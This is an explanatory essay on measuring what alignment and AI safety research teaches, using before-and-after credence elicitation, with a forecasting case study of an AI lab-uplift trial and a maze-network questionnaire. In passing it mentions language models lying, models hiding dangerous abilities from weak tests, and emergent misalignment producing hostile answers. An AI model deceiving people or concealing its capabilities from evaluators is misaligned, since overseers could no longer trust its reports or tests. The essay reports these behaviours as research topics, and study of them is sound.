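# Measuring what alignment research teaches the field by asking for beliefs before and after results

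## Why ask for beliefs before the results are known

One way to judge a study is to ask people what they believe about its question, show them the result, and ask them again. The more their answers change, the more they learned from the study, regardless of how good the paper looks. Economists, statisticians and psychologists developed most of this method. AI safety has one complete published example and several partial ones.

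Alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their designers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. It includes new training methods, tests for deception, and attempts to read what a model is doing from its internal activity. Suppose a foundation paid for forty alignment papers last year and wants to know which of them taught the field something. It could simply ask a few senior researchers which papers they learned from, but people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it. Psychologists have been measuring that tendency since the 1970s.

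### How evidence moves a belief

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0% to 100%. The credence someone holds before seeing a study's result is their *prior*, and the one they hold afterwards is their *posterior*. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the posterior that a result R should produce for a claim C:

$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

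Here P(C) is the prior, and the other inputs are how likely the result was if the claim is true and how likely if it is false.

Suppose a researcher gives a 30% prior to the claim that a certain lie detector for language models works on most models. A study tries the detector on one new model. The researcher thinks it has an 80% chance of working there if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if the claim is false, since this model could be an exception. The detector works, so the posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If it had failed, the posterior would have been 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10%. The study was worth running either way, because success raises the researcher's belief by 33 points and failure lowers it by 20. This change is called the *belief shift*, though there are better ways to calculate it than subtraction.

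### Surprising, true, important, informative

People often treat these four words as near-synonyms when they praise a paper. They come apart quite easily.

Imagine a paper reporting that models lie half as often when the prompt ends with a blank line. Almost anyone would find this surprising, because it is far from what they would have predicted. But the result could come from a bug in the scoring script, and a sensible reader who suspects this will barely change their beliefs. Some evidence suggests that readers do react this way. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) had people read about four psychology studies and rate how surprising each result was and how likely it was to replicate. The more surprised people were by a result, the less they expected it to replicate. This held for all four studies in the first experiment and for three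 of the four in the second.

A result can be true without being useful. Another study showing that larger models write more grammatical English may be correct, but everyone already expects that result and nobody will do anything differently because of it.

Suppose a company tests whether its model is hiding dangerous abilities, but the test is too weak to detect hiding, and the company reports that it found no hidden abilities. The question is important, but everyone expected that report, and it may well be wrong. The test would have given the same result whether or not the model was hiding something, so under Bayes' rule the result leaves the credence unchanged.

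*Informativeness* is how much a study changes well-founded beliefs about a question that matters. Suppose researchers are evenly split on how a tiny neural network will behave after a certain kind of training. Neither outcome would surprise them much, and nobody cares about the tiny network for its own sake. But if the result raises their confidence from 50% to 80% in a claim about how large models learn, the experiment was very informative. An informative study can also be misleading, because a well-run study sometimes gets the wrong answer by chance. People who changed their beliefs because of it were still right to do so at the time.

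In *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), Slovic and Fischhoff noted that people usually judge whether a study was informative by asking some version of "did I learn anything new?" or "did the results surprise me?" This mixes up surprise with learning, and to answer either question, readers have to compare the result with a state of mind they no longer have.

### Hindsight bias

Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld's 1949 review of a huge study of American soldiers in the Second World War. Lazarsfeld presented several false findings as the study's own and gave a reason why each was obvious. One was that southern soldiers stood the heat of the South Sea islands better than northerners because they were used to hot weather. He then told readers that these findings were false, and that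 they would have called the real ones obvious too.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once a result is known, that one would have predicted it. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating the outcome. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

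Students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read that the war had ended in stalemate without a peace settlement gave that outcome 48.0%, compared with 32.3% from those not told an ending. In all 24 such comparisons across the versions of the experiment, people who had read an outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also interpreted the evidence to fit the outcome they had read. For example, the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more relevant to people who believed the British had won.

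Fischhoff grants that some of this effect could be reasonable, since a person who learns how one colonial war ended has learned a little about colonial wars. So he ran the experiment again and told people to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The effect shrank only to 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked a third set of students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. He also describes a study in which people gave probabilities for various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall those probabilities. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to those that had not.

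If the panel (the people whose beliefs are asked for) reports its priors after seeing the result, hindsight pulls those priors towards the result, and the study looks less instructive than it was. For example, if hindsight adds 10 points to the prior remembered by the researcher who went from 30% to 63% on the lie detector, the measured shift drops from 33 points to 23, missing nearly a third of the real shift. The loss may be worse for surprising results, which should score highest, since Fischhoff found that reading about an outcome raised the odds people gave it by a larger factor when it had seemed less likely beforehand.

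People show the same bias when they judge scientific results. Slovic and Fischhoff described the designs of several experiments to participants, some of whom saw the actual results while the others considered the same results as hypothetical. Those who saw the actual results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. Asking participants to explain how the experiment could have come out the other way reduced the bias but did not remove it.

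Studies disagree about how large hindsight bias is. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the groups. They also repeated Fischhoff's "answer as if you had not known" experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated that same experiment with 431 Brazilians but found no significant difference, and pooling all their comparisons gave only 0.12. Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias about research results in either of their experiments. They suspect their procedure removed it, because everyone had to explain an alternative outcome before giving a rating. An older meta-analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight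 bias*, found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17 (about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups are of equal size).

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and none of the experiments tested alignment researchers. But expertise does not seem to reliably prevent hindsight bias. *Hindsight* describes a study by Dawson and colleagues of physicians at case conferences. Some estimated the chance of the correct diagnosis before hearing it, and others did so afterwards. In three of the four combinations of physician experience and case difficulty, the second group rated the correct diagnosis as more likely, and the gap averaged about 12 points. Those physicians thought the case had been easier than it was, which left them with less to learn from it.

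Hindsight bias is modest but varies in size, so nobody can subtract it afterwards without knowing how large it was for this panel and this paper, and finding that out would require the prior beliefs that nobody recorded. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence notes that the analyst who wrote an intelligence report, the official who used it and the overseer who grades it all judge it in hindsight. The author, the reader and the funder of an alignment paper are in the same position. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, an earlier report on historical judgment, recommends going back to whatever people wrote down at the time, such as a diary or an investor's notebook. For research results, someone has to make sure that such a record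 is made.

A dispute about *emergent misalignment* shows the problem with not recording beliefs in advance. Emergent misalignment is a 2025 finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects. On a forum where alignment researchers write, one commenter said this was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier, because they had always expected training to generalise in strange ways. Another replied that much of it was news, including that the models behaved like cartoon villains and not like something alien. Perhaps the first commenter would have given 80% to "narrow bad training causes broad bad behaviour", or perhaps they had a general expectation of trouble that almost any odd result would have fitted. Without a dated credence on a specific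 question, neither the first commenter nor anyone else can check which is true.

### Where the idea comes from

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Toussaert and Imai) traces the practice to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Milgram described the set-up to fourteen Yale students who did not know the results. On average, they guessed that about 1% of people would continue to the strongest shock. In the experiment, 26 of 40 did. Milgram later wrote that such predictions give "a benchmark from which to see how much or little we learn".

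In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley made this idea more formal. He proposed measuring the information in an experiment by how much it would reduce a person's uncertainty, on average, across its possible results. The amount depends on the person's prior beliefs, so the same experiment can be very informative for one person and uninformative for another who is already sure. Because the measure is an average, a particular result can still leave someone less certain than before, and they may have learned a great deal from it.

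Collecting forecasts stayed rare in social science until the 2010s. In *Predict science to improve science* (2019), the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed doing it systematically. They expected forecasts to help researchers interpret results, reduce the bias against publishing null results, and design better experiments. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) gives the reasoning in more detail. Journals tend to reject studies that find no effect because they compare the finding with zero. If experts predicted a large effect, finding none is informative, and their recorded forecasts prove that the result was unexpected.

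A study of lost wallets shows what a forecast adds to a positive result. Evans and colleagues recount that economists predicted people would return 69% of wallets whether the wallets held no money, about $13 or about $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. A reader who saw only these rates could easily explain why more money makes people more honest, and feel they had known it all along. The forecasts show that the economists expected no such pattern.

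Social scientists took up the idea. Evans and colleagues found 104 social science papers, released from 2015 onwards, that reported forecasts of their own results, with more than 41,000 forecasters in total. The proposal also led to a website, the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers can post a survey that takes a forecaster 5 to 15 minutes. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk about the plans for the site, Vivalt points out that the site gives researchers a time-stamped record held by a third party.

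Most of this work asks people once, before the result, which is enough to measure surprise. Measuring what they learned means going back to them afterwards. The full procedure goes like this:

1. Write a *result question*, which the study itself will settle, and a *target question*, the larger question the study bears on.
2. Choose the panel.
3. Collect the panel's priors on both questions before any member has seen the result, and store them with a date where nobody can edit them.
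4. Show the panel the result, with enough of the method to judge it.
5. Ask the target question again in the same words.
6. Compute the belief shift with a formula fixed in advance.
7. Check whether the shift was real learning or came from noise, error or misreporting.
8. Compare it with other measures, such as citation counts.

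## A complete case: forecasts before and after a laboratory trial of AI help

In the summer of 2025, a research non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI language models help beginners do laboratory biology. It also asked the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, to collect forecasts of the outcome. The institute later showed the same people the results. The trial was AI safety research on misuse, meaning people using AI to cause harm, rather than alignment research, because it didn't test whether the models do what their designers intend. But the measurement would work the same way for an alignment study, and the case includes a panel's priors, the result of one study, and the panel's posteriors.

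### The trial and the two surveys

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. The participants worked for eight weeks without a teacher on basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in making a virus. The main outcome, which the team fixed in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

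*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the forecasts of a 77-member panel made up of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results were in, the panel answered a result question about what percentage of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. It also answered a target question about how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, through deliberate or accidental release, that would kill at least 100,000 or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 took a second survey, after learning the trial's results and seeing each other's forecasts.

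### What the panel predicted

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel's median forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial's own team was further off than the panel. To work out how many people to recruit, it had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

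Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues warn that these comparisons are noisy because the groups are small. None of their four statistical tests between groups reached the usual 5% threshold. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, more than 75% of the samples gave the same ranking, which suggests that the order is fairly stable but far from certain.

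The ranking also depends on what counts as a good forecast. The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but their median forecasts imply that AI raises the success rate by a third, compared with a doubling for the superforecasters. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the trial's tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core tasks by about 32%, though anything from a 31% fall to a 135% rise was plausible. The virologists may therefore have been the better forecasters of how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

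Luck in the trial could also explain part of the gap between forecast and result. In the internet-only group, five out of 76 succeeded. By a standard formula, that is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the panel's forecast of 12% may have been right. In the AI group, four out of 77 succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. The panel was clearly surprised by this result, since its forecast of 27% is far outside that range.

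### A large surprise and a small shift

After learning the results, the panel barely changed its answer to the target question. The median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, so the median individual change was zero.

The fall is probably more than chance variation. If each of the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would happen less than 1% of the time. This assumes that they changed their forecasts independently, which is doubtful because they had seen each other's forecasts. But the fall was tiny compared with the disagreement within the panel. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

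Whether the drop from 0.3% to 0.2% is small depends on the scale. It is a tenth of a percentage point but a third of the estimated risk, and measures of belief change in bits or in distances weigh it differently. In both absolute and relative terms, it is much smaller than the difference between the predicted 27% and the observed 5%.

The panel's big error on one question had little effect on its forecasts for the other because several further steps separate the trial's result from an outbreak. Someone who learns that beginners mostly fail at basic tasks should also doubt that beginners could complete a longer, harder procedure, and the panel did lower its forecasts on that in-between question by more than its forecasts of an outbreak. But an outbreak also requires an accident or somebody who wants to cause one. Trained scientists can have accidents without help from AI, and the trial did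 not measure how often they do. The target question was also about 2028, while the trial tested models from 2025.

The forecasts suggest that someone could be badly wrong about the trial and still hold much the same view of outbreak risk as someone who was right. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best. This group's median estimate of the risk was 0.18% at the start, fairly close to the rest of the panel's, and later fell to 0.10%.

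Readers also disagreed about what the trial meant. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some people took the result as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real barrier, while others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough yet. A forecaster who holds the second view has little reason to lower an estimate for 2028. A November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives that view some support, because it found that the 2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

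The panel's answers about hypothetical results suggest that it thought trials like this were relevant to the risk, despite the small shift in its estimate. The institute asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, had asked similar conditional questions.

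So a trial of this kind could raise the panel's estimate by several times as much as this one lowered it. Scoring the trial only by the shift that followed would miss this possibility, which is why Lindley's measure averages over all the results an experiment might have had. Still, the panel didn't expect such results soon. After learning what happened in 2025, its median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The panel's members may also react to a result differently than they predicted.

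### Was the trial "very informative"?

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, called the result "very informative" in a February 2026 essay for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He gives two reasons. The result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and several of them lowered their risk estimates somewhat. It also helped establish how well beginners do without AI, which people had disagreed about. Policymakers can use that baseline for comparison if a later trial finds a bigger effect.

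The first reason is partly about surprise, which isn't the same as learning. Righetti is accurate in saying that "several" people lowered their risk estimates "somewhat", since 26 of 65 did and the change was a tenth of a percentage point. But whether they were right to do so depends on how strong the evidence was, and Hong and colleagues are more cautious about that in the trial paper than Righetti is in the essay. They write that "low event rates in both arms limit informativeness". Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

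Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had tripled the odds of success (successes divided by failures), the trial would have had about a 73% chance of detecting it. If AI had doubled the odds, the chance would have been only about 36%. Take a reader who starts out evenly split between "AI triples the odds" and "AI makes no difference". The trial had a 27% chance of finding no significant effect if the first claim is true, and at least a 95% chance if the second is, so the reader's credence in tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%:

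$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.5}{0.27 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.22$$

The same calculation gives about 40% for a reader who is split between doubling and no difference, which is a small change. The actual counts slightly favoured the internet-only group and would lower both figures somewhat further. The panel's median forecasts amount to multiplying the odds by about 2.7, so the trial was decent evidence against an effect that large but weak evidence against a moderate one.

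The trial's margins of error lead to a similar conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two success rates runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group, so the panel's forecast of a 15-point advantage for AI is well outside it. But the forecast also implies that the AI group's success rate would be 2.25 times the internet group's, and that is inside the interval for the ratio, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI may therefore double a beginner's chances, but when the chances are this low to begin with, doubling them adds only a few points.

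Righetti's second reason is more convincing. Before the trial, the median forecast of beginners' success rate without AI ranged from 8% among superforecasters to 30% among virologists, and the result is hard to reconcile with 30%. This knowledge should stay useful longer than the finding about AI, because the success rate of people who use only the internet doesn't depend on which models are on the market. But most of its value will come when somebody runs the next trial, so a survey of outbreak risk three months after this trial could measure little of that value.

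Righetti also warns against relying too heavily on the trial. It directly tested only one way AI might be misused, and it may underestimate how much the models could help people who know how to use them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models spot what was going wrong.

"Very informative" seems a fair description of what the trial showed about what beginners could do in mid-2025, but a generous one of what it showed about the risk of an outbreak. It's hard to say more from a single case. A shift of a tenth of a point might be unusually large for one study of such a remote danger, or unusually small for one that cost $1.9 million. Telling which would require measuring how far other studies move people's answers to the same question.

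### What the design cannot show

The second survey had no control group. Everyone who took it had learned the results, so nobody knows what the panel would have said after three months without them. Answers could also have changed because AI companies released new models during that time or because people had more time to think. Some people would probably have given a different number anyway, since few can reproduce an estimate like 0.3% from memory. To account for this, the institute could have picked part of the panel at random and asked them the target question again before showing them the results. The difference between their change and everyone else's would be the effect of the trial.

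The panel also saw each other's forecasts before the second survey, which makes it hard to tell how much the trial itself changed their estimates. Parry and colleagues report that estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey, and they suggest that both the trial's results and the other forecasts helped to build consensus. They may be right, but people who learn that their estimate is far from everyone else's often move towards the middle, so the estimates could have converged even if Active Site had never run the trial. To separate the two influences, the institute would have had to show the results first, ask again, and only then reveal the other forecasts.

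Twelve of the 77 forecasters didn't return to give a second forecast. Parry and colleagues give the full panel's starting median as 0.3% in the main text, but a footnote gives 0.3% for the 65 who returned and 0.2% for all 77. If the footnote is right, losing those 12 people changed the median by as much as the trial's results did, and comparing the full panel's first answers with the returning forecasters' second answers would have shown no change. Parry and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same 65 people both times, but that comparison doesn't show how the other 12 would have reacted.

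## Turning a paper into questions people can forecast

A panel can rarely forecast a paper's main claim as written. Two people could each give 70% to "researchers can control what an AI agent pursues" and mean different things. Somebody has to rewrite the claim as questions with definite answers before anyone can measure a change in belief.

Most studies need *conditional questions* as well as result questions, which the study settles, and target questions, which it only provides evidence about. A conditional question links the other two by asking, "If the study finds X, what is your credence in Y?" Answers to a target question alone can show that people changed their minds, but not whether the result was the reason.

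It's easiest to start with the target question by working out who would act differently because of the paper and what they would have to believe first. That belief is the target. The one or two measurements in the paper that would change it most then become the result questions.

### Tests of a good question

A good question can be read only one way, so everyone who answers it forecasts the same thing. It has a date and a fixed threshold, such as "at least 80% of lies" rather than "most lies", and it names who will decide the answer. It also gives no hint of what the study found. If a survey asks whether a lie detector will catch at least 92% of lies, people will guess that 92% came from the results. Asking for a percentage or offering several thresholds avoids this.

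*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the Forecasting Research Institute turned experts' loose ideas into questions people could forecast. The team drafted several versions of each question. They looked for cases where the answer would be "yes" even though the event the expert had in mind hadn't happened, or "no" even though it had. They also considered whether anyone could realistically settle the question, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind to answer it.

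For example, one expert suggested forecasting the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The team asked whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists. If he is unavailable, a panel of experts decides. This question is easy to settle, but forecasters have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology.

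### The maze questionnaire

In 2023 a team led by Alex Turner studied a neural network that steers a mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained the network by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which they always placed in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This is a small example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI system competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.

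Turner's team wanted to find out how the network represents its goals and whether they could redirect the mouse by editing the network's *activations*. These are the numbers the network computes when turning an image of the maze into a move. The team favoured shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent several goals that switch on in different situations.

Before publishing any findings, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted a questionnaire in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. It had four open questions and 34 credences to fill in, with 11 more in an appendix. Turner asked readers to answer in public comments before looking at anyone else's answers, and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

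One question that worked was whether "linear probes achieve >70% accuracy for recovering cheese-position in Cartesian coordinates" about halfway through the network. A linear probe is a simple formula for reading a fact off the activations, in this case where the cheese is. The question specifies the layer, the method and the threshold. Six people answered it in the comments, with credences between 60% and 80%, though one of them couldn't decide whether 70% was a high or a low accuracy.

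Another item began "We will conclude that" and claimed that retraining the network is "more promising" than editing it as a way to change how often the mouse goes for the cheese. One person answered "conclude what you want%". Another asked what "more promising" and "we will conclude" meant, and gave no number. Three others answered 60%, 70% and 95%. The item made the team itself the judge and didn't specify what evidence would lead to either conclusion, so people had to forecast the opinions of researchers who already had a favourite theory.

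A third item was whether "at least some decision-steering influences are stored in an obviously interpretable manner". One person answered 99% if this included the early layers' detection of the cheese, and 15% if it meant the layers near the end. If a panel split between those readings, its members would appear to disagree strongly even if they held the same beliefs about the network. The item also contained a hint, because its example was very close to what the team later reported. In the example, a positive activation marks where the agent is trying to go, and changing that activation changes where the agent goes.

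The wording also changed. The final version of one item asked about editing the network so that the mouse goes to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes, but one reply quotes a version without the 75% condition. That person gave a 35% chance of doing it with at most 0.01% of activations, while someone who answered the stricter version gave 15%. Because the wording differed, we can't tell how much of the gap is a difference of opinion.

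### How the predictions compared with the results

Turner promised a retrospective that would go through the answers. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) repeated the promise in the results post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. But none of the four posts in the project's series, TurnTrout's *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, is the retrospective, and a later copy of the questionnaire on Turner's website leaves the promise out. Readers have to piece the comparison together from the published results, which they can't do for most of the questions.

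For example, replies to the editing question gave anywhere from a 1% to a 40% chance that changing at most 0.01% of activations could redirect the mouse to "a range of maze destinations" in 75% of mazes. The paper that followed, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023), reports that changing one of the 32,768 activations at one layer, or about 0.003%, often redirects the mouse, but not to arbitrary places. In the comments under the results post, a team member estimated off the cuff that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. It is unclear whether these results meet the question's criteria.

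The team's own conclusions didn't settle the "we will conclude" items either. One was that the network would turn out to combine a part that pursues cheese with a part that pursues the top-right corner. Turner and colleagues write that the mouse does seem to have some kind of top-right goal, but that its goals are "richer" than those two. Forecasters who gave this item 85% and 15% could both claim to be right.

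The appendix did better, because its items were about measurable distances. Forecasters had to say which distances make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, "controlling for the other factors on the list". In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) tested these distances on about 5,200 mazes in which the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner. The one person who had given credences for all of them gave 90% to the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the data strongly supported that. The same person gave 92% to the number of steps between those two points. When this distance was analysed alone, the mouse took the cheese more often if it was fewer steps from that square, as predicted, but the effect reversed once the analysis included the other distances. The question was about the effect after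 controlling for those distances, so the 92% forecast was apparently wrong, though Grietzer and Turner warn against reading much into such reversals when the distances are so closely related.

The results post left the probe work for later, so it didn't include an answer to the well-worded probe question. It also postponed the work behind another 15 of the 34 credences, which were about how often the network's moves match its own estimates of future reward. A team member explained in the comments that the team had included some questions only "so it wouldn't be obvious what exactly we had found". Decoys are a reasonable way to avoid hints. But people spend time on them and can't learn how well they did unless somebody later finds the answers, so a team that uses decoys should run those tests too.

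The questionnaire also had no target question. Turner privately recorded credences on the larger claim that similar edits would work on language models, but readers forecast only the maze results. One commenter noticed part of the problem and asked whether the team had written down what it would expect if a given assumption held and what it would expect if it didn't. Without such a record, the commenter pointed out, people can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to.

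### Conditional questions

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how that would change under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. The median expert initially gave 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

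Conditional answers have to fit together, which gives a useful check. A forecaster's overall credence is the average of the two conditional credences, weighted by how likely each condition is:

$$P(U) = P(c)\,P(U \mid c) + P(\text{not } c)\,P(U \mid \text{not } c)$$

U is the target event and c is the condition. Someone who gives U a probability of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if c happens can give c a probability of at most 20%, because otherwise the probability of both happening would exceed 0.3%. This limit applies to each person's answers, but not necessarily to a group's medians.

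Most of the survey's participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If people revised their beliefs as they said they would, estimates of the risk should have risen towards 1.5%. Yet the later panel in the biology trial started with a median estimate of about 0.3%. This is only weak evidence that people don't revise their beliefs as they predict, because the two panels had different members and slightly different questions. Perhaps the virology test seemed less alarming once an AI had passed it and no epidemic had followed.

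To judge a study, a panel should answer questions conditioned on what the study finds, such as "if this study finds that models can hide their goals." This is different from "if models can hide their goals," because the study could be wrong.

Small changes in a condition can reverse whether it raises or lowers a forecast. In the conditional trees project, experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems took away many people's access to money, votes or movement by 2030. A reader found this odd, since such a "warning shot" might frighten governments into action. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that a similar group of worried participants in another of its studies said warning shots involving many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates. It added that only four to six experts had answered each of these questions in the trees project, so the difference could also come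 from who happened to answer.

### Conditional trees and the value of a question

A study could be relevant to hundreds of questions, and the *conditional trees* method is a way to choose among them. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The team offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

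The value of a question is the amount the forecaster expects its answer to change their belief about the target:

$$V = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

D is *relative entropy*, a measure in bits of how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no claim, moving from credence q to credence p gives

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

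This is Lindley's measure of an experiment, applied to one question. Because a forecaster who is already nearly certain about U can't learn much, the team divides V by the forecaster's total uncertainty about U, which equals the value of a question that would settle U completely.

The researcher from earlier gave a 30% credence to a lie detector working on most models. The test had a 38% chance of succeeding, which would raise the credence to 63%, and a 62% chance of failing, which would lower it to 10%. The formula gives 0.24 bits out of a possible 0.88, so the researcher expects the test to remove about 27% of the uncertainty.

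Questions about extinction score far lower. The best in the study, about AI causing many deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were worth nine times as much on average as the popular ones. But the ratings come from eight people who spent no more than a minute on each question.

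The method also takes a lot of work. Language models may reduce it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and settled them several months later. But a question can be easy to settle and still provide little information about the target, so someone would also have to check how informative such questions are.

### Starting from the decision

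The Unjournal's *Pivotal questions* project starts instead with a decision and works towards the papers. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate social science research in public, asks charities and funders which open questions most affect their choices and helps them rewrite those questions to have measurable answers. For example, a funder might want to know how much a 16-week course of therapy raises people's reported happiness, compared with giving them the money the therapy would cost.

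The organisations then record their beliefs. The Unjournal picks two to five relevant papers and pays experts to evaluate what each one implies for the question. The authors and the organisations respond, and The Unjournal collects updated beliefs. Finally, a report gives an overall estimate, which also settles any public forecasts on the question. Unlike in the maze questionnaire, the people who settle the forecasts are independent of the papers' authors. Forecasters are still partly predicting what the report's writers will think.

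Starting from the decision prevents the common mistake of reading a paper first and then choosing a target question that suits it. It also gives several papers the same target, so a funder can compare them. The pilot covers topics such as the price of cultivated meat and the measurement of wellbeing, and The Unjournal says technical AI safety is less likely to be in its area. However, it has begun to list forum posts whose writers say what would change their minds. This list, the *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer*, covers about 39 posts and leans towards AI safety, so it would be an easy place to look for target questions in alignment.

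### When people disagree about what an experiment shows

People with different theories of how advanced AI will behave often disagree about whether an experiment bears on the target at all. This is the hardest problem in writing forecasting questions about alignment, and careful wording doesn't solve it. For example, one comment under the maze study's results called them strong evidence for shard theory. A reader of the follow-up statistics replied that the network was too weak to show much about how smarter agents make decisions.

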